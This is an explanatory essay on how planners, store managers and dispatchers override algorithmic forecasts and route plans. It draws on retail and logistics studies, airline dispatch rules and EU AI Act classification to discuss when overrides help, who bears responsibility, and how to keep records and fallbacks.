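Big retailers produce too many forecasts for anyone to review each one. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied how planners adjusted AI forecasts. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, they used 30 million forecasts from a major European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day, together with data such as weather and holidays. Khosrowabadi concludes that companies should help people recognise when they need to intervene, so they can leave the system alone the rest of the time.

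Forecasts are convenient to study because later sales show whether the software's figure or the person's was closer, unless the shop sells out. Suppose 35 people want a sandwich one day, but the shop stocks only 20 and sells the last one at noon. Its records show sales of 20. If the software then recommends 36, a manager who remembers selling 20 may cut the order to 24, and the shop runs out again.

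This is censorship bias, in which the manager treats recorded sales as if they were the whole demand. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found behaviour consistent with it in an upmarket supermarket chain's orders of perishable products. After a product had sold out, the people placing orders were more likely to order less than the software proposed. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a familiar figure, predicted these cuts more strongly, but censorship bias did more to cause another stockout.

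The researchers then tested a remedy on additional data and found that blocking the cuts that looked like censorship bias would reduce these self-inflicted stockouts at a reasonable inventory cost. A milder version would require the manager to give a specific reason for cutting an order after a sell-out, such as "the school next door is closed this week". That would prevent many of the bad cuts while still allowing the informed ones.

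Raising an order can make more sense, especially when the software is simple. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a Chinese chain that introduced recommendations in some shops and not in others. The system used a moving average, the average of recent sales. The trial covered about 20 shops for over six months in 2019 (Chong, *Digitally-assisted empowerment*).

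Service levels, which measure how reliably a shop has what customers want, improved by 2.9% without extra stock. The time managers spent ordering fell from 72 minutes a day to about 45. Managers often ordered popular products earlier than the system recommended, or in larger quantities, because they expected demand to rise. They tended to postpone orders for slow-moving products to avoid overstocking.

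In Chong's examples, managers ordered more drinks during a heatwave and knew that shops in business districts had to prepare for large purchases of snacks for company events. A moving average is slow to reflect such changes. If a shop normally sells 40 bottles of water a day and a heatwave doubles sales to 80, a ten-day average rises only to 44 after the first hot day. A manager who has read the weather forecast can order much closer to 80.

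However, the trial compared shops that had the system with shops that didn't. No group had to follow every recommendation, so the 2.9% improvement doesn't show that the overrides helped. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, is much more critical of the managers. It reports that they overrode the algorithm most when it was most accurate and least when it was least accurate, a pattern the paper calls the "compliance trap".

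The suggested cause is that managers follow the system when demand is erratic and the decision feels difficult, but rely on themselves when it feels easy. This is backwards, because steady demand is easy for the algorithm too. A manager who feels confident about an ordinary Tuesday's milk order should usually accept the system's quantity. On the day of a street festival, the same manager may well have more relevant information than the software uses, even if the right quantity feels harder to judge.

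### Bigger boxes at Alibaba

Some overrides happen because people can't easily carry out the plan. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouse workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm told them which items to pack in which box and in what order. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this slowed packing.

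Sun and colleagues distinguish information deviations from complexity deviations. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a coat will squash flat, and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly. Nine items may fit in a small box if the worker turns each one the right way, but taking a bigger box is easier.

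The researchers changed the algorithm instead of trying to make workers more obedient. The new version predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a bigger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large experiment, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages that the new version targeted, workers switched to a bigger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

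If a depot's drivers keep ignoring a route with six awkward U-turns, telling them to follow it is unlikely to help. The route may be feasible on paper, but the drivers won't make all those turns. The dispatcher should add a penalty for U-turns, or a longer time for each one, and let the solver find a route that people will drive.

### Protecting a colleague from a correct plan

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts, some of them truck drivers, who had used an AI planning system for several years. The logistics company DB Schenker supported the research and gave the researchers access. The experts came to trust the system despite its obvious imperfections, but they also overrode decisions that were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being.

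The interviews show that this happens and why, but not how often. Whether the override is an error depends on what counts as a correct plan. For the planner, it is the plan with the lowest cost that meets the constraints. If the company also cares whether its drivers are exhausted, but nobody has put that into the planner, the override may be correcting an incomplete objective.

Suppose the cheapest plan gives one driver a 62-stop round for the third day running, and the dispatcher gives it to someone else at an extra cost of €15. The dispatcher has judged that a rest for this driver is worth at least €15. The company may well agree. If so, it should add a rule to the planner, such as that nobody drives more than two rounds of over 50 stops in a week. The solver can then search all 200 routes for the cheapest way to follow the rule, which may cost less than the dispatcher's swap. If the company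 disagrees, it should say so openly instead of leaving the dispatcher to make the same decision every morning.

Supermarkets provide good evidence that overrides can reveal an objective missing from the software. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* analysed 19,417 combinations of products and shops, across five shops. Managers consistently moved orders away from the busiest days because they considered the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the ordering software did not account for. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it did better than the managers.

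Some protective overrides should not become rules. On a given morning, a dispatcher who spares a tired driver can make the same change as one who saves the easy rounds for friends. A three-month record of who got which rounds will usually show the difference. The company should also check who gets the harder work instead. If a new colleague always gets the hard round so that one driver can have a lighter day, the dispatcher has only moved the problem.

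### Overreacting to a visible mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than a person. It leads to under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. A dispatcher hears about the planner's mistakes all day because drivers and customers ring to complain, but gets no calls about the 196 routes that were fine.

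In the study of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, Chen and colleagues found that drivers' trust in the scheduling tool and their willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. At the depot, overreacting to a mistake can cost more than the mistake itself. If one bad route leads the dispatcher to change ten sound ones the next morning, the company loses €400, at the earlier figure of €40 per needless change.

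Calling the software "AI" can make the reaction stronger. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises University of Arkansas research that combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. After poor performance, people adjusted forecasts more if they came from a system labelled AI, even when a traditional model performed identically. The researchers think people expect more from AI, so they are more disappointed when it fails.

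The other findings are fairly reassuring. The system's performance affected people's behaviour more than its label did. People lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller adjustments as the system improved. The retailer in the field data changed both the software and its label, so evidence about the label's effect has to come mostly from the laboratory.

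People may also give AI less credit for doing well. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical series of results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. The experiment measured beliefs, not changes to a plan, but users may need to see a longer run of good results from an AI planner than from a colleague before they have the same confidence in it.

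Frequent updates can make trust harder to build. In the interviews with logistics experts, inconsistencies and repeated efforts to improve the system made it harder for people to understand and control. This is compatible with the Arkansas finding that people notice improvement, because a planner can improve on average while an update changes which routes it gets wrong. The dispatcher's knowledge of its weak points is then out of date. Whoever installs an update should tell the dispatchers what changed and which kinds of route to watch.

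*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. But a company that allows changes only to keep people happy should expect some of those changes to make the plan worse.

After a mistake, it is most useful to look for other errors that could have the same cause. If the planner sent a tall van under a low bridge because someone had entered the wrong bridge height, the dispatcher should check every route that uses that bridge. The mistake is no new reason to doubt routes on the other side of the city. McKinley and colleagues recommend training people to override a forecast only when they know about a special event missing from the system's data, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's shortage.

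### Moving one stop

Once the dispatcher has a good reason to override, the next decision is what to change. The obvious choice is to edit the route on the screen, but it is usually better to correct the data or rule that produced it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Correct the wrong input or constraint.
2. Solve the problem again, changing as few routes as possible.
3. Compare the new plan with the old one, including stops that nobody meant to change.
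4. Record the reason.
5. Set a date when the correction expires.

Van 13 is due at the bakery at 8:30, but the roadworks block the bay until ten. Van 12 will be nearby around then, so the dispatcher drags the bakery onto its route, between stops 26 and 27. The detour takes 14 minutes and the delivery takes four, which adds 18 minutes to van 12's route.

This change lengthens Van 12's day from 483 minutes to 501, which is still within the 510-minute limit. But it also delays the van's arrival at the pharmacy from 11:44 to 12:02, two minutes after the pharmacy stops accepting deliveries. The dispatcher was thinking about a bakery and a different van, and had no particular reason to check the pharmacy.

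If the dispatcher instead enters the bay's opening time and reruns the solver for these two vans, the bakery stays on van 13 but moves to later in the round. The figures for van 13 are invented.

| Plan | Bakery | Pharmacy | Total extra driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8:30, bay blocked | 11:44 | – |
| Bakery dragged to van 12 | 10:10 | 12:02, too late | 9 min |
| Opening time entered, two vans solved again | 10:20 | 11:44 | 6 min |

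Dragging the stop adds only nine minutes of driving overall because van 13 saves five minutes by skipping the bakery. The solver's version is still better, and it makes no one late.

The dispatcher limited the solver to vans 12 and 13 so that it wouldn't change routes someone had already checked. If the solver can't find a workable plan with those two vans, the dispatcher can add a third nearby van before including all 200.

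Some knock-on effects don't break a rule. If van 12 had taken the bakery, its spare time would have fallen from 27 minutes to nine, or less than nine seconds for each of its 63 stops. A shorter detour that got the van to the pharmacy at 11:58 would have passed every check but probably still failed on an ordinary day. The dispatcher should therefore look for red warnings and also compare the spare time before and after the change. A van that returns later may also delay the next van that needs its charger.

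*Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that drivers who change their routes may disrupt the packing of the van, which workers load to match the order of the stops, as well as increase fuel use and delivery times. In the solver's version, the bakery's crates should no longer be near van 13's doors. If the van isn't loaded yet, someone has to give the loaders the new order. If it's already loaded, the driver may have to lift the crates out of the way at every stop until 10:20, and the dispatcher should allow time for that.

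This procedure can fail because the planner has no field for the missing fact, or because the solver needs an hour and the vans leave in ten minutes. The dispatcher then has to edit the route directly, run the feasibility checks on every van that gained or lost a stop, and report any missing field. If there isn't time for those checks, leaving one parcel for the next day may be safer than moving it to a van whose new route nobody has checked.

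### A reason and an expiry date

Correcting the planner's input fixes the plans for the rest of the week, while editing the output fixes only one morning's plan. But a correction becomes an error if nobody removes it once it is out of date. If the roadworks finish on Friday and the restriction stays in the planner, van 13 could drive six unnecessary minutes every working day, or about 25 hours a year. No check would find the error, because the plan would satisfy every constraint.

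A record for the bakery could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Planner's proposal | Van 13 at the bakery at 8:30 |
| Correction | Bakery accepts deliveries from 10:00 |
| Reason | Roadworks block the loading bay |
| Source | Van 13's driver, by phone, Monday 5:40 |
| Expiry | Friday evening |
| Result | Delivered at 10:22, no wait |

The reason for an override should be something another person could check. "Customer preference" or "operational issue" is too vague, because nobody can tell a month later whether it still applies.

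A correction's expiry date should depend on how long the underlying fact stays true. A correction for a driver's dentist appointment applies for one day, and one for a Thursday market applies every week. One for a low bridge needs a review date but no automatic expiry, because the bridge's clearance won't increase. When a correction is about to expire, the planner should prompt the correction's owner to decide whether to renew it. Safety restrictions should stay in place until someone responds.

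### Learning from recorded overrides

If users keep making the same override, the planner is missing something. Amazon had this problem on a large scale. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that the company's drivers often departed from the routes its software planned. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave researchers a set of routes driven by experienced drivers and challenged them to predict the order in which drivers would visit new stops.

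*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) describes an entry that found patterns in the drivers' routes, such as the order in which they visited delivery zones, and turned these patterns into constraints for a conventional solver. A depot with a good record of overrides could do something similar to produce a list of rules that a dispatcher could read and correct. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) instead tries to infer from past routes what drivers are optimising, rather than assuming it is travel time alone.

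Following drivers' habits can add little travel time. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) compares routes for one Amazon round. The solver's fastest route took 172 minutes of travel, the route the driver drove took 177, and a route that resembled the driver's took 174.5. This is only one example, but it suggests that asking how much time each preference adds is more useful than asking whether the driver or the software was right. The company can then keep the preferences that are worth the extra time.

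The paper also criticises the challenge for rewarding similarity to drivers' routes without considering total cost. That criticism applies to any system that learns from overrides, because it can learn bad overrides as easily as good ones. A model trained on overrides by the supermarket managers who cut orders after selling out would copy those cuts and cause more stockouts. The company should separate overrides based on a checkable fact from those based on habit, then test any new rule on past orders before adding it to the planner.

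People can also build their knowledge into the planner as general rules. Columbia Business School describes DeepStock, an inventory system at Alibaba that learned not to place large orders when stock was already high and to respond more strongly when demand picked up. Experienced managers expect this behaviour, but AI systems without such rules sometimes failed to learn it reliably. DeepStock shortened the time products spent in warehouses without causing more stockouts, and by late 2025 it managed more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

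Temporary overrides need different treatment. If the depot trained a model on this week's routes without the expiry dates, the model could wrongly learn that the bakery prefers deliveries after ten, and van 13 would keep arriving late in the morning long after the roadworks had ended.

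## Assigning responsibility for a plan

Suppose a van from the depot hits a low railway bridge. The dispatcher approved its route that morning along with 199 others, and the dispatcher's is the only name on the approval. The company will probably look at the dispatcher first, although other people entered the bridge's height, chose the software and decided that one person should check 200 routes in two hours.

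### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person operating an automated system is blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

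One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

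The driver was looking down before the crash and might have braked in time, so some of the blame was fair. Elish objects that blaming the driver hides the role of other people who had at least as much control, such as whoever decided to switch off the automatic braking.

Formal rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under that rule. A software contract could put a dispatcher in the same position if it counted the planning software as having worked whenever it displayed the plan before release.

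Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technician's screen had indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. A depot can reduce this risk by keeping evidence of what happened and tracing the fault before it blames anyone.

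Reviewers may also feel less responsible for a plan than others later hold them to be. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented an AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. Individual accountability for errors fell by nine percentage points, and the accountability they attributed to the AI rose by eight. A dispatcher could therefore check a plan from an "AI colleague" less carefully and still take the blame for its errors.

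### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policy documents on human oversight and argues that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse. When people distrust an algorithm, officials make it acceptable by promising that a person will check its decisions. But most of the evidence Green reviews shows people accepting wrong advice and overriding good advice. The algorithm's faults remain, and when one causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer who was supposed to catch it.

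Green describes a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to deploy such a system. Green says that if nobody trusts an algorithm without frequent overrides, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

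Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A dispatcher, however, can verify that a van is overloaded and may know that a loading bay is blocked. The field studies of overrides in logistics support Green when changes are based on opinion, but they also show that people who have information the software lacks can improve on it. Green accepts that research could probably improve oversight and calls the size of that improvement an open empirical question.

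Green also argues that even reliable oversight would make leaders and vendors less accountable. This happens when an organisation treats the reviewer's approval as a replacement for everyone else's responsibility. An organisation can avoid this by writing rules that keep the others responsible too.

Green proposes instead that an agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A company can do most of this without a public vote. Before any dispatcher signs off on a plan, the manager who buys the planner could sign a page giving its expected fault rate, the share of faults that dispatchers caught in a trial, and the reasons for using it despite those faults.

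### How US airlines release a flight

Airlines already divide responsibility for plans that software helps to compute. Before a scheduled US flight, the captain and an aircraft dispatcher on the ground both approve a dispatch release, which lists the airports, the minimum fuel and the type of operation. *Responsibility for dispatch release*, a rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) that was still in force in July 2026, allows them to sign "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". The dispatcher can let someone else sign for a particular flight but can't delegate the authority to dispatch.

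eCFR's *Flight Operations* makes the airline responsible for operational control, and makes the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. If either of them thinks the flight can't operate safely as planned, the dispatcher has to cancel it or release it again on different terms. In an emergency, the captain may depart from the normal rules as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who knows of an emergency but can't reach the captain may declare it and act alone. Both explain themselves afterwards, and the dispatcher has ten days to send a written report.

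eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* covers what the two must know. No flight may start unless a dispatcher specifically authorises it, apart from short stops already in the release. The dispatcher must be thoroughly familiar with the weather along the route and must pass the reports and forecasts to the captain. The release for a domestic flight on instruments must also name an alternate airport, unless the forecast for the hour before and after arrival gives a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles.

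These rules give no responsibility to the software. They also can't guarantee a good review. In the flight-planning experiments, an early suggestion from the computer misled pilots and dispatchers alike, and a second signature adds little if the same suggestion has misled both people who sign.

Commercial pressure can also weaken the arrangement. In 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed after a mechanical failure, killing all 88 people on board. Accident investigators recommended that airlines not suggest that a crew continue a flight to protect the schedule, according to *AC 120-101 CHG 1*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

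### What a freight company can copy

A depot can copy the rule that either person may stop a departure. A driver who sees that the van is too tall for a bridge should be able to hold it without first having to persuade anyone. The depot can also copy the emergency rule that people act first and write the report later.

Requiring specific authorisation for every departure is harder, because the dispatcher can check only 12 of the 200 routes carefully and the other 188 vans would have to stay in the yard. The depot could require it only for routes where a fault would have very serious consequences, such as those carrying dangerous goods. The other vans should leave on the authority of the manager who decided that nobody needed to read their routes, and that manager's name should be on the release.

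The airline signature is poorly suited to delivery plans. It covers one flight, and a dispatcher who signed the same statement for 200 routes in two hours would be claiming a belief they couldn't have formed. A captain has legal command of the aircraft and will be on board, whereas a van driver who refuses a route may lose a day's pay. The airline standard also concerns only safety, while many faults in delivery plans involve cost or lateness, and giving two people a veto over a route because it might run ten minutes late would be silly.

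Another airline rule may suit a depot better. In supplemental operations, which usually include all-cargo flights, the captain shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations. The director can delegate the work of starting, diverting or ending a flight, but not the responsibility for it. In the same way, a depot manager could ask a dispatcher to check routes but remain responsible for the decision to release them.

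### Who answers for what

It is fair to hold people responsible for what they could have changed. The vendor controls the planner's method. The operator, meaning the company that runs the vans, controls the data, the constraints and the objective. The reviewer controls how well they carry out the checks they were given, and managers control time, staffing and authority. Who should answer for the van under the bridge depends on how it got there:

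| What happened | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The data had the right height, but the planner ignored it | Vendor |
| Somebody entered 3.8 metres instead of 3.2 | Operator |
| Nobody gave the planner a height constraint | Operator, or the vendor if the software had no place to enter one |
| A warning appeared on a route that the dispatcher had ten minutes to check | Reviewer |
| The dispatcher had 36 seconds per route, or no power to hold the van | Managers |

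Several rows can apply at once. If someone mistyped the height and the dispatcher also ignored a driver's warning, the operator and the reviewer each bear some responsibility.

The company should put this division of responsibility in its contract with the vendor and in the dispatcher's job description before an accident happens. In Jefferson County, the vendor and the school district were still disputing who had approved what long after the buses ran late. The reviewer's duties should be a short list of tasks, such as "read the 12 flagged routes, ring the drivers about access, compare yesterday's stop times with the forecast". If the job description instead makes the dispatcher responsible for "ensuring the plan is correct", the dispatcher becomes responsible for everyone else's mistakes too.

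It is easy for no one to be responsible for slow changes. In their joint statement *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, 42 researchers and practitioners (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) warn that models can get worse unnoticed as conditions change. They think the hardest question is often who is accountable when recommendations drift, and how fast the company can detect and correct the problem. If stops take a few seconds longer each month, nobody makes a mistake on any particular day. So whoever is responsible for the stop-time figure should have to correct it whenever the weekly average differs from it by more than 30 seconds.

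### The decision record

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) opens with an imaginary bank whose AI-assisted lending team has wrongly rejected qualified applicants. The loan officer followed the workflow, the vendor says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance staff can't find a single decision that caused the harm. A depot would have the same trouble assigning responsibility for a plan if its only record of the review were a click on "approve".

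eCFR's *Records and Reports* requires an airline's dispatch release to include or have attached the latest weather reports or forecasts available when the captain and dispatcher sign it. The airline must keep the release for at least three months and records of its radio contacts with the crew for 30 days. Attaching the weather is the most useful part to copy, because it lets a later reader judge the decision by what the captain and dispatcher could have known at the time. A planner's data changes all day, so the depot has to save a copy of the inputs with the plan.

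A record for the depot could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan version | Monday, third plan, with the planner's software version |
| Inputs | Orders as of 4:40, Sunday evening's list of working vans, four minutes per stop |
| Automatic checks | All six checks on 200 routes, no violations |
| Checks by a person | 12 routes read, listed by number, and 188 not read |
| Changes | Bakery moved later on van 13's round |
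| Reasons | Roadworks block the loading bay until ten, according to the driver |
| Time and staff | One dispatcher, 5:00 to 7:00 |
| Released by | Dispatcher for the 12 routes, depot manager for the other 188, at 6:52 |

Software can fill in most of this, so the dispatcher only has to type the reasons and confirm the checks. The entries for unread routes and available time matter because a record with only the dispatcher's name and a timestamp would help make the dispatcher a moral crumple zone. With those entries, anyone investigating the bridge accident can see whether the dispatcher was supposed to read that route.

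The company should record approvals in the same detail as overrides. If it records only overrides, a dispatcher who approves a plan unchanged does not have to explain that decision.

### Why people don't object

A dispatcher may have the right to reject a plan but good reasons not to do so. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting an AI's advice, even when the rejection was correct. ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that in this research, by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the AI's recommendation, even if their decision was justified and turned out better. The researchers conclude that fear of punishment makes employees follow the AI against their better judgement, according to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI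 advice*. De Véricourt also co-wrote the statement by Cohen and colleagues, so the statement and the research aren't independent evidence. A controlled experiment also can't show how common such managers are in real depots.

Slightly unfair blame can be enough to stop a sensible dispatcher from correcting a plan. Suppose a dispatcher receives five units of blame for a bad result after an override, one unit for a bad result after following the plan, and none for a good result. If the dispatcher is 70% sure that a change would help, the expected blame is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following the plan, so the dispatcher leaves a route that they think is probably wrong. They would have to be more than 83% sure before overriding became the safer choice. If managers also give one unit of blame for successful overrides, as in the experiment, overriding is never safer, however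 confident the dispatcher is.

Successful overrides are also hard to see, because nobody finds out whether the original route would have caused a delay. But if the dispatcher moves a delivery and the van is late, everyone knows about it.

Targets can unintentionally discourage people from disagreeing with a plan. A quota of routes approved per hour penalises a dispatcher who stops to ring a driver. A target for following the software penalises good changes along with bad ones. Cohen and colleagues report that many of the shift schedules shop managers settle on break the availability limits recorded in the system, because the managers know which limits are flexible. These changes are often useful, but they would count as failures under such a target. A minimum number of overrides would be no better, since a dispatcher could meet it by making needless changes.

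Paying dispatchers for good results is an expensive way to get them to check plans. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. As a rough example, suppose the depot pays a bonus for every route that runs without a fault, 2% of routes are faulty, and a careful check catches 65% of the faults. A dispatcher who checks nothing earns the bonus on 98% of routes, while one who checks carefully earns it on 99.3%. If the dispatcher values the effort of a check at €1, the bonus has to be at least 1/0.013, or about €77 per route, to make checking worthwhile. If the planner improves until only 0.2% of routes are faulty, the bonus has to be about €770.

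It is cheaper to pay dispatchers for doing the agreed checks and to verify occasionally that they do them properly. When an override goes badly, the manager should judge it by the recorded reason and information. The manager should also review an equal number of bad results from routes that nobody changed, so that dispatchers who accept the plan may be questioned too.

### Something to do instead

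The authority to stop a plan is of little use if the company has no backup plan. A captain, for example, can give up on the destination more easily when there is an alternate airport. If the depot's dispatcher rejects all 200 routes at half past six without a backup, no parcels go out, so in practice the dispatcher will release the routes.

A weak fallback can fail badly, as it did at Southwest Airlines in December 2022. A winter storm disrupted flights across the United States just before Christmas. Other big airlines recovered within days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights over the holiday period and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation. The storm had left crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, told employees that the airline had aircraft available but its software couldn't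 match crews to them.

Staff had to do the matching by hand, partly from phone calls in which crew members said where they were. They nearly finished several times, but new disruptions undid their work. Southwest recovered only after it cut its schedule to about a third of normal for several days, which gave it time to move crews and aircraft back into place.

Southwest's software had already stopped being useful, so its schedulers didn't need permission to overrule it, but they lacked a method that could keep up. The depot would have the same problem. If a dispatcher needs 15 minutes to build a route by hand, they can build eight in two hours, and all 200 would take 50 hours. Planning by hand is a reasonable fallback for a few vans but not for the whole depot.

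The depot could instead keep yesterday's routes, adjusted to today's orders by a simple program that runs separately from the planner. In the earlier example, such a plan cost €1,090 for ten vans instead of €1,040, so using it for the whole depot would cost about €1,000 a day more, a modest price for being able to reject a bad plan. If that program also fails, the depot needs a list of deliveries that can't wait, such as medicines, and permission to postpone the rest. The dispatcher also needs a deadline for deciding, which would be half past six if switching plans takes half an hour.

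### Keeping the skill to plan by hand

A fallback that depends on people works only if they remember how to do the job. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems, and that lost skill may have been a major reason they didn't recover. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the nose was extremely high and started again when a pilot correctly lowered it.

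Elish doesn't oppose automation and points out that it has made flying much safer overall. But automation also leaves people to handle the rarest and hardest situations with less practice. *The Symbiotic Relationship of Humans and AI* (2025), from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, similarly argues that full automation in companies limits people's involvement and their chance to learn.

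The depot can keep its dispatchers in practice by having one of them plan one van's route by hand each morning before seeing the planner's version. If the dispatcher's route costs 10% more than the planner's €104, the extra cost is about €3,000 a year. The van could drive the better of the two routes, which would reduce that cost, and the dispatcher could compare them to see what they had missed.

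To prepare for a morning when the planner is down, the depot needs a drill a few times a year in which it runs one district from the fallback plan, with real orders and the planner switched off. Planning one van is not enough preparation. New dispatchers should take part early, because they have never planned a round without the software. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so the depot should time each drill and hold drills more often if the dispatchers get slower.

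## Meeting the legal tests for human oversight

A company can divide responsibility for a plan in its contracts and job descriptions, but it can't use them to remove duties the law imposes. Laws that protect workers often concern the review itself, such as whether a person with real authority decided to suspend a courier. Transport safety law mostly concerns the schedule, so a lorry timetable that requires speeding is illegal even if a competent dispatcher spent an hour checking it.

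This table gives a rough first sort for a company in the EU.

| What the system does | AI Act's high-risk duties | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | Transport safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves pallets in a warehouse | Usually not, but machinery law covers robots | No | No | No |
| Chooses the order of a lorry's stops | Usually not | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Offers jobs to the nearest courier | Generally not | Possibly | Yes, on a platform | Depends on the vehicle |
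| Ranks drivers for shifts by their past behaviour | Yes | If no person really decides and the effect is serious | Yes, on a platform | Yes, for driving and rest times |
| Suspends couriers' accounts | Usually | If no person really decides | Yes, on a platform | No |

### When task allocation is high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Some planning software may not count as AI, because the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation software.

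For logistics, the most important high-risk category is employment. It includes systems intended to make decisions about the terms of someone's work, promote or dismiss people, monitor and evaluate them, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or traits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a logistics company's shift scheduler as an example of a high-risk system. It ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, declined offers and ratings, and gives the best performers the most important shifts, while the others may get fewer shifts and less pay.

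A system that assigns work by workers' availability, their distance from the delivery or whether they hold a forklift permit generally isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Neither is a system that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge when one goes missing, as long as the company doesn't also use it to assess performance.

A small change to a planner can make it high-risk. Suppose the depot's planner allows four minutes per stop for every driver, and the vendor offers an upgrade that learns each driver's speed and gives the longest rounds to the fastest drivers. The upgrade would probably make the forecasts more accurate. But the draft guidelines count "inferred productivity traits" as personal characteristics, so the upgraded planner could well be high-risk. The depot could avoid this by having the planner learn a separate time for each type of stop instead of for each driver.

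Splitting the functions into separate programs that work together doesn't change whether the system is high-risk. If one module scores drivers and another uses the scores to assign rounds, the European Commission treats them as a single system, and it applies the same principle to linked AI agents. Adding a dispatcher who approves the result doesn't change the classification either, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

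### Why much freight routing is outside

Choosing the order of a van's stops doesn't evaluate the driver, so ordinary routing doesn't fall into the AI Act's employment category. The Act also has a category for safety components in road traffic, but under the draft guidelines it covers only road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems that a member state has formally identified as critical, not a parcel company that plans its own routes.

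An amendment in July 2026 also narrowed the term "safety component". According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function. But a component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, even if it is called an optimiser.

These boundaries could still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft is not binding, but it is the best available indication of how regulators will interpret the Act.

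### What Articles 14 and 26 require

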